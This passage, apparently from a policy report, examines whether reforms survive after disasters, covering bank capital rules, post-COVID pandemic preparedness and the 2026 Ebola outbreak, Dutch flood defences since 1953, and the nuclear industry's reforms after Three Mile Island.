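Switzerland, by contrast, has moved toward stricter rules. In June 2025 its government proposed that UBS hold about $26 billion more capital. UBS is now so much larger than the Swiss economy that the country might not be able to afford another rescue, and Swiss voters had seen Credit Suisse collapse two years earlier.

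### Why rules loosen between crises

*Regulatory Cycles* (2018), by Jihad Dagher of the International Monetary Fund, examines ten famous financial booms and busts since the eighteenth century. During the booms, governments tended to loosen regulation and supervision of banks, which encouraged more risk. After the busts, angry voters demanded strict rules, but governments did not always keep them through the next boom. The American savings and loan crisis followed this pattern. In the early 1980s, Congress gave struggling mortgage lenders more freedom, and many of them took big risks and failed. In 1989, Congress passed a rescue and a stricter law.

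In 2012 the legal scholar John Coffee offered an explanation for why bank regulation tightens after a crisis and then weakens. He argued that a crisis briefly unites millions of people who each care a little about bank regulation, but banks care much more and keep lobbying after the public loses interest. This resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle, except that here the banks benefit from the public's loss of interest.

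All ten of the booms Dagher studied ended in a crash, so they do not show how often governments relax rules without causing a crisis. Roberta Romano, another legal scholar, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the politics of crises. She argues that laws written in a panic are often badly designed, and that Congress should give them expiry dates so that it has to review them later.

### Correction or decay?

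In *Capital rules for the real economy*, Bowman (2026) makes a similar case for the current changes. When the Fed introduced the surcharge for the largest banks in 2015, it promised to review the formula regularly but never completed a review. The formula used fixed dollar amounts, so inflation and economic growth pushed banks into higher surcharges even if they had not become riskier. Bowman also argues that high requirements drive business to nonbanks, which regulators watch less closely, and points out that much mortgage lending has moved to nonbanks over the past 15 years.

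The argument about inflation is strong. Inflation makes a rule with fixed dollar thresholds stricter every year without anyone deciding to tighten it, so correcting for this doesn't mean regulators have forgotten the lessons of the crisis. The proposal would also tie the formula to economic growth in future, which even a supporter of high capital requirements could accept.

The argument about nonbanks is weaker. Kress reports that banks' share of lending to households and businesses rose between 2011 and 2016, while their capital requirements increased. American banks were also more profitable than European ones throughout the period, despite stricter requirements. Kress doubts that banks will use the freed capital to lend more, because the largest banks spent a record $33 billion buying back their own shares in the first quarter of 2026.

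Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed when it issued the proposals, supported seeking comment on them. In his *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, Powell (2026) says that the post-crisis rules made banks much more resilient, but that regulators should re-examine them regularly. This would be more reassuring if regulators had also tightened some rules. Instead, within about a year they have relaxed the leverage ratio and the stress tests and proposed to relax the risk-weighted rules and the surcharge, while the Fed has reduced the number of its supervisors.

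Kress estimates that the 2026 proposals would lower the largest banks' common equity from 13.4% of risk-weighted assets to about 12.9%. The ratio was 5.5% in early 2009, so this would undo a fairly small share of the increase since then, about one-sixteenth. However, the looser leverage rule and the smaller supervisory staff would make it easier for banks to take risks that the capital ratio does not measure, as SVB did.

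## What governments kept and dropped after COVID-19

Congress loosened the rules for large banks eight years after it passed the Dodd-Frank Act. The United States reversed course sooner after COVID-19. The WHO ended the international emergency in May 2023, and by the summer of 2025 the United States had emptied its White House pandemic office of staff, cancelled vaccine research and given notice that it would leave the WHO.

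If governments learned more from larger disasters, COVID-19 should have produced the most lasting reforms. By official counts it killed more than 7 million people, about 9,000 times as many as SARS. About 1.2 million of them were American. The WHO estimates that deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021 exceeded the normal number by 14.9 million. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the pandemic to cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024.

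### The international rules

In June 2024 governments amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting and handling outbreaks. The amendments, which took effect in September 2025, create a higher level of international alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. The United States rejected them, arguing that they would give the WHO too much influence over American policy, although the WHO can only recommend measures to governments.

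The WHO Pandemic Agreement is more ambitious but not yet in force. Governments began negotiating it in December 2021 and adopted it in May 2025. According to Think Global Health, it is the first international agreement to oblige countries to work towards spreading the manufacture of medical products more widely. But governments left the hardest question, pathogen sharing, to an annex, and the agreement cannot take effect without that annex, as The Star's *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026) explains.

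The annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement covers what a country gets in return for sharing a dangerous virus. Vaccine makers need samples, or at least the genetic sequence, as early as possible, but the resulting vaccines are often too expensive for the countries where new viruses appear. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 for this reason, and in 2021 rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccine. Under the agreement, manufacturers that join the system would offer the WHO 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make during a pandemic, and at least half of that would be free.

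Developing countries want users of the material to sign binding contracts when they receive it (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026, *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries*). Drug companies have long worried that such conditions would slow research in an emergency. Both sides have a reasonable case, which is partly why the talks have taken so long. In September, negotiators were still discussing which pathogens to cover and which laboratories and databases could take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November, they again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement.

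The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, has funded laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers in poorer countries since 2023. Its first two rounds of grants totaled $885 million. When governments created the fund, the World Bank and the WHO estimated that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion more in international funding a year, so the two rounds covered about 4% of two years' need.

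The American withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered it. He cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the size of the American contribution. The complaint about COVID-19 had some basis, because the WHO had been slow to challenge China's account of the outbreak. But the United States had been the WHO's largest donor, and after losing that funding the WHO cut its planned budget by about a fifth and its staff by nearly a quarter.

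### What the United States dismantled

Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in 2022, four years after the first Trump administration dissolved a similar unit. The office was supposed to settle which agency was in charge, a question that had caused trouble in the 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise. According to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, the office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 and none from mid-2025. In July 2026, with an Ebola epidemic growing in Central Africa, the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to run it. She was the only health official there. The White House told NOTUS that three of its policy councils now share the work.

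The law establishing the office never changed, so on paper the reform was intact throughout.

The cuts to vaccine research were more deliberate. In May 2025 the US health department cancelled awards of up to $766 million to Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other types of influenza. In August it wound down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, that used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a piece of a virus so that the body learns to recognize it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said these vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections. Protection against catching COVID-19 did fade within months, but protection against severe illness lasted longer. The technology's main value in a pandemic is speed. Regulators authorized the first mRNA vaccines eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence, whereas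 new vaccines had usually taken years.

The health department also tried to take back about $11 billion in pandemic grants from state and local health agencies, saying the pandemic was over. A court blocked this for the states that sued. In March 2025 the department announced that it would cut its staff from 82,000 to 62,000, including about 2,400 jobs at the CDC, though it later brought some people back. The CDC then went almost a year without a confirmed director. The Senate narrowly approved Erica Schwartz in August 2026 after a fight over vaccines (Miranda, 2026, *CDC gets a new chief as agency faces questions over its direction*).

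Wastewater monitoring is one of the cheapest tools the United States gained from COVID-19. Infected people shed virus whether or not they see a doctor, so sewage samples can reveal an outbreak before hospitals notice it. The CDC began building a national monitoring network in 2020. In 2025 the administration proposed cutting the network's budget from about $125 million a year to $25 million. Congress kept the CDC's overall 2026 budget close to its earlier level, which made a cut that deep less likely.

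### Limits on public health powers

State governments, which hold most public health powers in the United States, had begun to restrict them long before 2025. By early 2023 at least 30 states had passed such laws, according to a count by the Washington Post. They differ a great deal:

- In Pennsylvania, voters amended the state constitution in 2021 so that a governor's emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.
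- Ohio let its legislature cancel state health orders and stopped local health boards from quarantining people who had not been diagnosed with a disease or exposed to one.
- Florida made local emergency orders expire after seven days, with extensions up to a total of 42.
- North Dakota barred state officials from requiring masks.

Pennsylvania's amendment leaves every measure available if elected representatives agree to continue it, while North Dakota's law rules out one measure in advance, whatever the next disease is like. The North Dakota law is a reaction to the details of COVID-19, and it could be harmful if the next virus is deadlier and masks work better against it.

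### What Britain accepted

Britain held a long public inquiry. Its chair, Heather Hallett, published a report on preparedness in 2024 and five more by the autumn of 2026, on political decisions, health care, vaccines, procurement and the care sector. *We coped, but only just* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2026) concluded that the health services had come close to collapse.

In its November 2025 report on political decisions, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the government had done "too little, too late". It cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. It also concluded that faster action in February 2020 might have made a lockdown unnecessary. The head of the statistics regulator later wrote to the inquiry about how the report had presented its modelling, according to the inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page.

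The UK Government (2026) broadly agreed with the report's 19 recommendations, two of which were for Northern Ireland alone, but its detailed responses committed to less. The table also includes the recommendation from the first report that Hallett had called the most important. Ministers avoided committing to it in January 2025, according to *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025).

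| Recommendation | The government's answer |
|---|---|
| An independent statutory body for emergency preparedness | Sidestepped |
| Separate committees for strategy and operations in a long crisis | Now the default in official guidance, but the prime minister of the day decides |
| Publish expert advice at the earliest opportunity | Scientific advice "as and when appropriate" |
| Make emergency regulations expire, typically after two months | Left to the government of the day |
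| A legal duty to assess how decisions affect children | Declined, for fear of a box-ticking exercise |
| One website listing all restrictions | Existing websites instead |
| Review the law on civil emergencies | Agreed, with a review due by March 2027 |

Some of these answers are defensible. For example, a duty to assess the effect on children could well become a formality in a crisis. But most of the softened commitments would have limited what ministers can do or hide in the next emergency, and guidance gives weak protection because a future prime minister may ignore it.

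Britain's planning has improved more clearly. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026) replaced the 2011 influenza plan, which the government had abandoned in practice six years earlier. In autumn 2025 thousands of people took part in Exercise Pegasus, the country's largest pandemic exercise, which tested parts of the new command structure. The government has promised to publish the findings this winter, a much shorter delay than for the report on Exercise Alice, though publication will not ensure that anyone acts on them.

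Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* grades the government's progress on 36 recommendations. In September 2026 it rated 11 as on track, 13 as making moderate progress, six as making little progress and six as rejected. The group is campaigning for stronger oversight and may grade strictly, but it has good reason to keep checking. Care Rights UK's *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* points out that some 30 British inquiries into health care scandals made more than 1,400 recommendations over three decades, and that researchers found evidence that institutions had carried out only about 300. Institutions may have carried out some of the others without keeping good records.

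The UK government must now report its progress every May and November, starting in November 2026. Nobody imposed such a timetable after Exercise Cygnus in 2016, and most of the exercise's lessons had not been fully implemented when COVID-19 arrived.

### Spending before, during and after

| Spending | Before | Peak | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO core budget, two years | $3.8 billion (2020–21, set in 2019) | $5.0 billion (2022–23) | $4.2 billion (2026–27) |
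| Foreign aid for health, per year | About $40 billion (2019) | $80 billion (2021) | $39 billion (2025) |
| Main US preparedness grant to states and cities, per year | $675 million (2020) | Tens of billions, with emergency grants | $735 million (2025) |
| US wastewater monitoring, per year | No national network | About $125 million | $25 million proposed for 2026 |

The aid figures are estimates by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. The American grant has grown in dollars since before the pandemic, but by less than prices, which rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025. The WHO's core budget is also smaller after inflation.

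Britain spent between £310 billion and £410 billion on its pandemic response. Its new strategy includes about £1 billion for health protection, or roughly 0.3% of that. According to Pulse's *Government to invest £1bn as part of pandemic readiness strategy*, the money covers day-to-day spending until 2028–29 and capital investment until 2029–30. Any later spending, including replacing masks in the 2030s, will depend on future budgets.

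### Why the defences weakened

Ontario's respirators expired and nobody replaced them. In the United States, by contrast, officials chose to remove much of what the country lost after COVID-19. They could defend that choice to their voters because Americans never agreed on what had gone wrong.

After 9/11, ten commissioners from both parties produced a single account of the failure. Members of Congress proposed a similar commission on COVID-19, but Congress never created it. A House subcommittee investigated instead, and in December 2024 its Republican majority issued a report that criticized lockdowns and mandates and concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory. The Democrats published their own report. Many people concluded that the government had acted too slowly, while others thought it had done too much and saw an office designed to coordinate the next response as a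 threat.

Distrust followed from this disagreement and made it worse. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who thought public health officials were doing a good or excellent job fell from 79% in March 2020 to 50% in January 2022. Officials caused some of this decline themselves by reversing their advice on masks and sometimes presenting guesses as settled science. The decline matters if trust helps to limit infections, as the comparison by Bollyky and colleagues suggests. Rebuilding trust probably takes much longer than replacing a stock of masks, which a country can do in a year or two. The distrust has also spread to older vaccines. The share of American kindergartners vaccinated against measles fell from about 95% before the pandemic to 92.5% in 2024–25, and the country has since had a record-breaking measles outbreak.

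Fatigue is harder to measure, but it fits Downs's account of people who lose interest because a subject discourages them. By 2022 most people wanted to stop thinking about the virus. That spring England stopped testing sewage for it, and the British government sold a vaccine manufacturing centre in which it had invested more than £200 million.

Debt often helps explain why governments dropped pandemic measures, and it limits what poorer countries can spend. It explains less in the United States, even though federal debt there rose from 79% of national income in 2019 to about 100% in 2025. The proposed cut to wastewater monitoring would save $100 million a year, a tiny fraction of what Congress added for homeland security in 2025.

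### The case for pulling back

Governments pulled back partly as a reasoned response to the harm restrictions had done. Between 2019 and 2022, American eighth-graders' average score on the main national mathematics test fell by eight points, and students generally lost more ground in districts that kept schools closed longer. Sweden kept its primary schools open. It had far more deaths in 2020 than Norway or Finland, but its excess mortality from 2020 to 2022 was among the lowest in Europe.

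Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee develop this argument in their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They point out that many experts doubted before 2020 that broad closures would do more good than harm, and that officials then adopted them but did little to weigh the harm in public. They also find that American states with stricter rules did not have clearly lower death rates before vaccines arrived. That comparison is difficult because governments tighten rules when deaths are rising and people in states with looser rules also stayed at home, but it still puts the burden of proof on those who would close schools for a year again.

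New Zealand had very few deaths, but its royal commission made the same criticism. It found that some restrictions lasted longer than necessary, against public health advice, and that more than half of a NZ$60 billion pandemic fund went to things not directly related to the pandemic. The New Zealand Government's release *Government responses to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026) attacks the previous Labour government over these findings, so its summary is not neutral. Still, the promised changes are sensible. In a future pandemic, ministers will publish the advice behind any major decision on individual rights within five working days. The government accepted only 21 of the commission's 63 recommendations in full, and it will review its existing health law instead of writing a separate pandemic law.

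Hallett, who thought Britain had locked down too late, also wanted emergency regulations to expire after about two months. People who disagree about how strict the rules should have been can therefore agree that legislatures should review them regularly. Pennsylvania's amendment fits this view, but the cuts to vaccine research and sewage testing do not, because research and testing don't restrict anyone. A country that detects an outbreak early and has a vaccine soon afterwards needs lockdowns less, so people who most regret the closures of 2020 have a strong reason to keep both.

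Better evidence would also help. In its *FPH policy response to the DHSC pandemic preparedness strategy 2026*, Britain's Faculty of Public Health asks the government to fund evaluations of measures such as distancing, and warns that research funding in this area is falling. Without such studies, governments will have much the same argument about closures in the next pandemic.

### What lasted, and the Ebola epidemic of 2026

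The scientific gains have survived best, largely because they do not depend on one government. Moderna opened an mRNA vaccine plant at Harwell in England. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, offered Moderna up to $54 million towards a final trial of its bird flu vaccine. The offer was a small part of what the United States had withdrawn, but it kept the vaccine in development. Britain has also resumed testing wastewater. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* describes new tests that look for the genetic material of many pathogens at once in wastewater and patients.

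African countries gained the most in genomic surveillance, the reading of virus genes to identify viruses and follow their spread. The number with public laboratories that could do this rose from seven in 2019 to more than 40 by 2024. According to Africa Confidential's *Ebola exposes preparedness gaps* (2026), an index published in July rated African countries 30% better prepared on average than in 2021. Such scores warrant caution, because one index ranked the United States first in 2019 and the country then fared poorly in the pandemic.

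The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026, and it was already severely testing what governments had kept after COVID-19. The outbreak has become the second largest ever recorded. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. At the end of that month, Euronews' *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo* (2026) reported that deaths had passed 6,000.

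After COVID-19, the leading industrial countries adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. In early September, 113 days after the declaration, allAfrica's *Ebola and Africa's Preparedness Dividend* (2026) described Africa's response system as the most capable the continent had ever had, but noted that the Bundibugyo virus had no licensed vaccine, treatment or rapid test. The existing Ebola vaccine, which researchers tested during the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, targets a different species. Think Global Health's *The Race to Develop an Ebola Bundibugyo Vaccine* counts five candidates, so researchers did respond, though too slowly for thousands of people.

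An earlier outbreak in the same provinces, from 2018 to 2020, shows how much a vaccine may matter. Armed groups attacked health workers then too, but teams vaccinated more than 300,000 people, and the outbreak ended with about 3,500 cases. The comparison cannot isolate the vaccine's effect, because the United States also helped pay for that response and has since closed its aid agency.

A vaccine would not have solved everything either. Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning* (2026) reports 81 verified attacks on health care since May. One massacre in November killed 66 civilians and interrupted the monitoring of more than 1,000 patients' contacts. Of the 720 deaths in the three weeks before the WHO's November update, 452 happened outside treatment centres, often among young children whom health workers had not reached in time.

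The virus also reached Kenya and Nigeria. By mid-November neither country was finding new cases, and both had begun the 42-day countdown to declaring the outbreak over.

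## Reforms that lasted: Dutch flood defences and American nuclear plants

Most of what governments built after COVID-19 is too recent to show whether it will last. People often cite two older reforms as proof that a society can learn from a disaster and remember the lesson. The Netherlands has been improving its flood defences since a disastrous flood in 1953, and American nuclear plants still belong to an inspection scheme that their owners set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institutions have survived, but more than a thousand kilometres of Dutch dikes still fall short of the legal standard, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in American nuclear safety came from the reforms.

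### The flood of 1953

On the night of 31 January 1953 a storm drove the North Sea over the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and broke them in 67 places. The flood killed more than 1,800 people and covered over 150,000 hectares, according to Van Dantzig's *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956). The damage came to about a tenth of the country's yearly output.

Engineers had some warning that the dikes were too low. They had traditionally built them just high enough to hold back the highest flood on record. In 1939 P. J. Wemelsfelder, a Dutch engineer, plotted fifty years of high tides at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam. Higher tides were steadily rarer, but nothing in the data suggested a maximum, which meant that the sea would eventually exceed any record. A committee the government appointed in 1940 reached the same conclusion, but the war and reconstruction took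 priority.

After the flood the government quickly appointed a group of engineers, the Delta Committee. It recommended closing four of the six sea inlets in the south-west and raising the dikes along the other two, which had to stay open so ships could reach Rotterdam and Antwerp.

### How high to build a dike

Since no dike can stop every flood, the committee had to decide how much protection was enough. David van Dantzig, a mathematician in Amsterdam, treated this as an insurance problem. He added the cost of raising a dike to the sum the country would have to set aside today, at interest, to pay for all expected future floods. The best height is the one that makes the total smallest.

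Suppose the land behind a dike holds €1 billion of property, a flood would destroy all of it, and the sea overtops the dike once in 100 years on average. The expected loss is €10 million a year. At 4% interest, a fund of €250 million would cover that loss forever. Van Dantzig's figures for Hook of Holland imply that each extra 75 centimetres of dike height makes a flood about ten times rarer. Suppose each 75 centimetres costs €10 million.

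| Extra height | Yearly chance of a flood | Sum to cover future floods | Cost of the work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | €250 million | €0 | €250 million |
| 75 cm | 1 in 1,000 | €25 million | €10 million | €35 million |
| 1.5 m | 1 in 10,000 | €2.5 million | €20 million | €22.5 million |
| 2.25 m | 1 in 100,000 | €0.25 million | €30 million | €30.25 million |

Going from 1.5 to 2.25 metres costs €10 million and saves only €2.25 million, so it isn't worth doing. If engineers can choose heights between those in the table, the best is about 1.3 metres.

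The method does not easily account for deaths. Van Dantzig did not want to put a price on a life, and he noticed that any price he thought acceptable would barely change the best dike height. In the example, doubling the value of everything a flood destroys adds only about 23 centimetres. He proposed multiplying the property value by a factor to allow for lives and the shock of a disaster. He wrote that the responsible authorities should choose the factor because science could not supply it.

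Van Dantzig thought dikes that could withstand a sea level of about 6 metres would be safe enough. For the densely populated west, the Delta Committee chose 5 metres at Hook of Holland, a level the sea would exceed about once in 10,000 years. *Optimal safety standards dike ring areas*, a later study from the Dutch government's economic research bureau, supports his view that 5 metres was too low. Areas along the upper rivers eventually got a much weaker standard of once in 1,250 years.

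*From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2009) corrected a more basic flaw in Van Dantzig's solution, which returns to the same chance of flooding after each round of work. In a growing economy, each flood destroys more than the last one would have. If the property behind a dike doubles in value, the chance of a flood has to halve to keep the expected loss the same. A country can therefore maintain its dikes perfectly and still face rising expected losses if it doesn't also revise its standards.

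### The works, and the high water of 1993 and 1995

Parliament made the committee's plan law in 1958, and the main works took until 1997. The government had intended to close the Eastern Scheldt, one of the inlets, with a solid dam. Fishermen and environmentalists objected in the 1970s, so the government built a barrier with movable gates instead and opened it in 1986. The last big structure was the Maeslant barrier, a pair of floating gates that can shut the shipping route to Rotterdam.

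The rivers got less attention. Residents along the branches of the Rhine opposed dike upgrades that would destroy old houses and landscapes, and much of the work went undone. In December 1993 the Meuse flooded parts of the southern province of Limburg. Early in 1995 the rivers rose again, and the authorities evacuated about 250,000 people because they feared the dikes would give way.

The dikes held, but parliament passed an emergency law within months to speed up the upgrades, and the government later widened the rivers at more than 30 places. Organizations often learn little from near misses, but this one was hard to mistake for a success because a quarter of a million people had just left their homes. The high water came about forty years after the 1953 flood, and memory of a disaster has usually faded by then. The state of the river dikes suggests that the earlier flood alone had not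 been enough to keep the work going everywhere.

### A fund, a commissioner and a timetable

The next reform began in 2007, when the government appointed a second Delta Committee. No Dutch disaster had prompted it, but Hurricane Katrina had struck two years earlier and concern about sea levels was growing. The committee's advice led to the Delta Act, which took effect in 2012. The act created a Delta Fund for water projects and a commissioner who reports every year and makes recommendations to the cabinet. Officials reassess the whole strategy every six years.

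The Delta Programme's *Delta Plan* sets out flood protection work in detail for six years and in outline for six more. The ministry pays half the cost of the main dike upgrades, and the regional water authorities, which are elected and levy their own taxes, pay the rest.

Since 2017 the law has also based its flood standards on the risk to each person. Nobody behind a dike should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood in any year, and the standard is stricter where a flood would kill many people or do great damage. The ministry must review the standards every 12 years, which partly answers Eijgenraam's objection. All the main dikes must comply by 2050.

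### The dikes that still fall short

The Dutch dikes are still a long way from meeting the standard. In January 2026 the minister told parliament that 230 of the 1,400 kilometres that need strengthening met it, after about ten years of work. The letter, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), also acknowledges missed milestones and costs that have risen faster than inflation. The country has been finishing about 23 kilometres a year and needs to finish about 49 to meet the deadline. The ministry has nevertheless told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the upgrades are generally on schedule. It tackles the most dangerous stretches first, so the risk has probably fallen faster than the kilometres completed suggest.

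The Delta Programme (2024) reported that 80% of people had the basic level of protection in 2020 and expected only 82% to have it by 2029. The last 31 kilometres of an older upgrade programme are not due until late 2027, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision*.

Money is part of the problem. The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* estimates that the measures planned between 2015 and 2050 will cost about €38 billion, while the budget is about €29 billion. The gap of about €9 billion is up from an earlier estimate of €3.4 billion, mainly because inspections found that more dikes need work.

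In the same January letter, the minister proposed weaker standards for some stretches. On the island of Schiermonnikoog, the permitted chance of failure would rise from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 100, which would remove most of the need for a planned upgrade. Officials had originally made cautious assumptions about how many people could evacuate in time, and newer simulations show that floods in some places would be less deadly than they thought. This looks more like correction than decay, because the 1 in 100,000 limit stays the same. But the minister proposed only reductions, and cited rising costs as a reason for precision. The next review will be more convincing if it also raises a few standards.

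In September 2026 the commissioner, Co Verdaas, presented the second six-yearly reassessment. It concluded that the country could not continue on its present course, according to Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026). Verdaas wants the country to start preparing a replacement for the Maeslant barrier now. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that the Netherlands spends just over €11 billion a year on water and climate protection, about 1% of national income, and that Verdaas thinks it needs to spend at least 2%.

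The Netherlands is one of the few countries that give an official the job of pointing out every year that their flood protection is inadequate, though a water commissioner can be expected to ask for more money for water. The cabinet has to hear the warning even when nothing has flooded, but it does not have to act on it. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026) found that nearly three-quarters of the measures it examined from the first phase of the freshwater programme ran late. Karremans's *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić over de prioritering* (2026) records that a member of parliament questioned the infrastructure minister in October about moving €567 million from restoring nature in the country's large waters to repairing ageing concrete structures. The move funded maintenance at the expense of another part of water policy.

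Verdaas told CNN that the Dutch had trusted their engineers so completely that "we forgot how vulnerable we are", according to Dutch Water Sector. Dutch flood protection does not seem to depend on public fear, but it does depend on politicians continuing to fund it.

### Has the sea tested it?

The Netherlands has not had another flood like that of 1953, but this is only weak evidence that its reforms worked. The water at Hook of Holland reached about 3.85 metres that night. By Van Dantzig's estimates, the sea gets that high about once in 270 years. The chance that it would not reach that height again in the next 73 years was therefore exp(-73/270), or about 76%. The country would probably have escaped a second disaster even if it had only repaired its old dikes.

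The structures are better evidence, because engineers can measure a dike without waiting for a storm. The Maeslant barrier has also closed against storms, in 2007 and 2023. In July 2021 extreme rain killed more than 180 people in Germany and about 40 in Belgium but nobody in the Netherlands. Less rain fell in the Netherlands, though, and small rivers in Limburg still caused a great deal of damage.

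### The accident at Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry reformed itself after an accident that caused no immediate deaths. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water and shut down. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. An indicator light made the valve appear closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

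Very little radiation escaped. Still, about 140,000 people left the area, according to The Option Space, a newsletter that examines the accident as a possible precedent for AI policy.

Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had faced the same valve failure in September 1977, eighteen months before the accident. They had also cut back the emergency cooling, but they caught the mistake in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged the company to warn its other customers, but it had not done so when the accident happened.

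President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under Dartmouth College's president, John Kemeny, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It blamed "people-related problems" more than equipment, as Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* reported at the time. The Kemeny Commission's *Attitudes and Practices* says that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Witnesses repeatedly used the word "mindset" to mean a belief that the plants were already safe enough.

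The Kemeny Commission was just as critical of the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress had created the NRC in 1974 to separate safety from the promotion of nuclear power, but the Kemeny Commission found it too preoccupied with licensing plants to put safety first. When a problem affected many plants, the NRC labelled it "generic" and could then license each plant without solving it.

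The NRC responded with many new requirements. Operators had to train on simulators, companies redesigned control rooms and emergency instructions, and every plant needed an evacuation plan for the surrounding ten miles. The NRC also stationed its own inspectors at every plant. Kemeny's group wanted a single administrator to replace the five commissioners, but Carter and Congress kept the five and gave the chairman more authority.

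### Hostages of each other

The industry's own reform was more unusual. In December 1979 the companies that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends weeks studying each plant, and INPO then rates it from 1 to 5. The ratings are not public, but INPO has presented them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so those whose plants are badly run face pressure from their peers.

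The companies face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. After the accident, they formed a mutual insurer to cover damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Federal law gives the companies an even more direct financial stake in each other's safety. If an accident does more harm than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of every other reactor have to contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million for each reactor.

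The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why competitors would accept all this. In most industries a rival's accident is an opportunity, but after Three Mile Island, nuclear executives believed that another meltdown anywhere could lead the public and the government to close all their plants. Each company's survival therefore depended on the worst operator in the country.

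Rees also showed the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner changed little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh assessment of its management, and the two top executives soon left. INPO knew about the problem first, but its criticism had much more force after the NRC closed the plant.

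After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators around the world used INPO as the model for a similar international association.

### How much safer did the plants become?

Most of the indicators improved greatly. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and none by 2000. The NRC's count of significant safety events fell from more than two per reactor in 1985 to about 0.1 in the late 1990s. Workers' total radiation dose per reactor dropped by more than 80% between 1980 and 2000. Plants generated 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000.

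INPO's contribution to this is difficult to determine. The NRC introduced new rules for the same plants at the same time. Many reactors were new in the 1980s, and their staff would have fixed early faults anyway. In the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which made lost output more costly to plant owners. Companies that specialized in nuclear power also bought plants from smaller utilities. There are no similar American plants outside INPO to compare with its members. INPO also keeps its ratings secret, which may encourage frankness but prevents outsiders from checking whether the ratings predict trouble.

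No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. This is somewhat better evidence of improvement than the absence of a second 9/11, because there have been many more chances for an accident. Commercial water-cooled reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 400 years before Three Mile Island, and have since run for more than ten times as long. If the accident rate had never changed, the chance of at least ten times as much operating time passing before a second meltdown as before the first would be about 9%. So the plants probably became safer, though the calculation cannot show why.

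American nuclear plants also came close to a serious accident at least once, at Davis-Besse, where an earlier stuck valve could have warned the operators of Three Mile Island. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only about a centimetre of inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection, and INPO had not found the damage on its visits either.

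### What the reforms cost

Critics object that making plants safer meant building hardly any more of them. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors in the early 1980s, and The Option Space notes that the NRC did not approve another until 2012. Shortly after the accident, the editor of a nuclear industry magazine wrote that it had put the industry "on probation", which according to MIT Technology Review (2009) lasted thirty years.

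Three Mile Island was only part of the reason. Construction costs were already rising steeply in the 1970s, and demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident and had ordered very few since 1974. But the new rules made the remaining projects more expensive, since companies had to redesign half-built plants.

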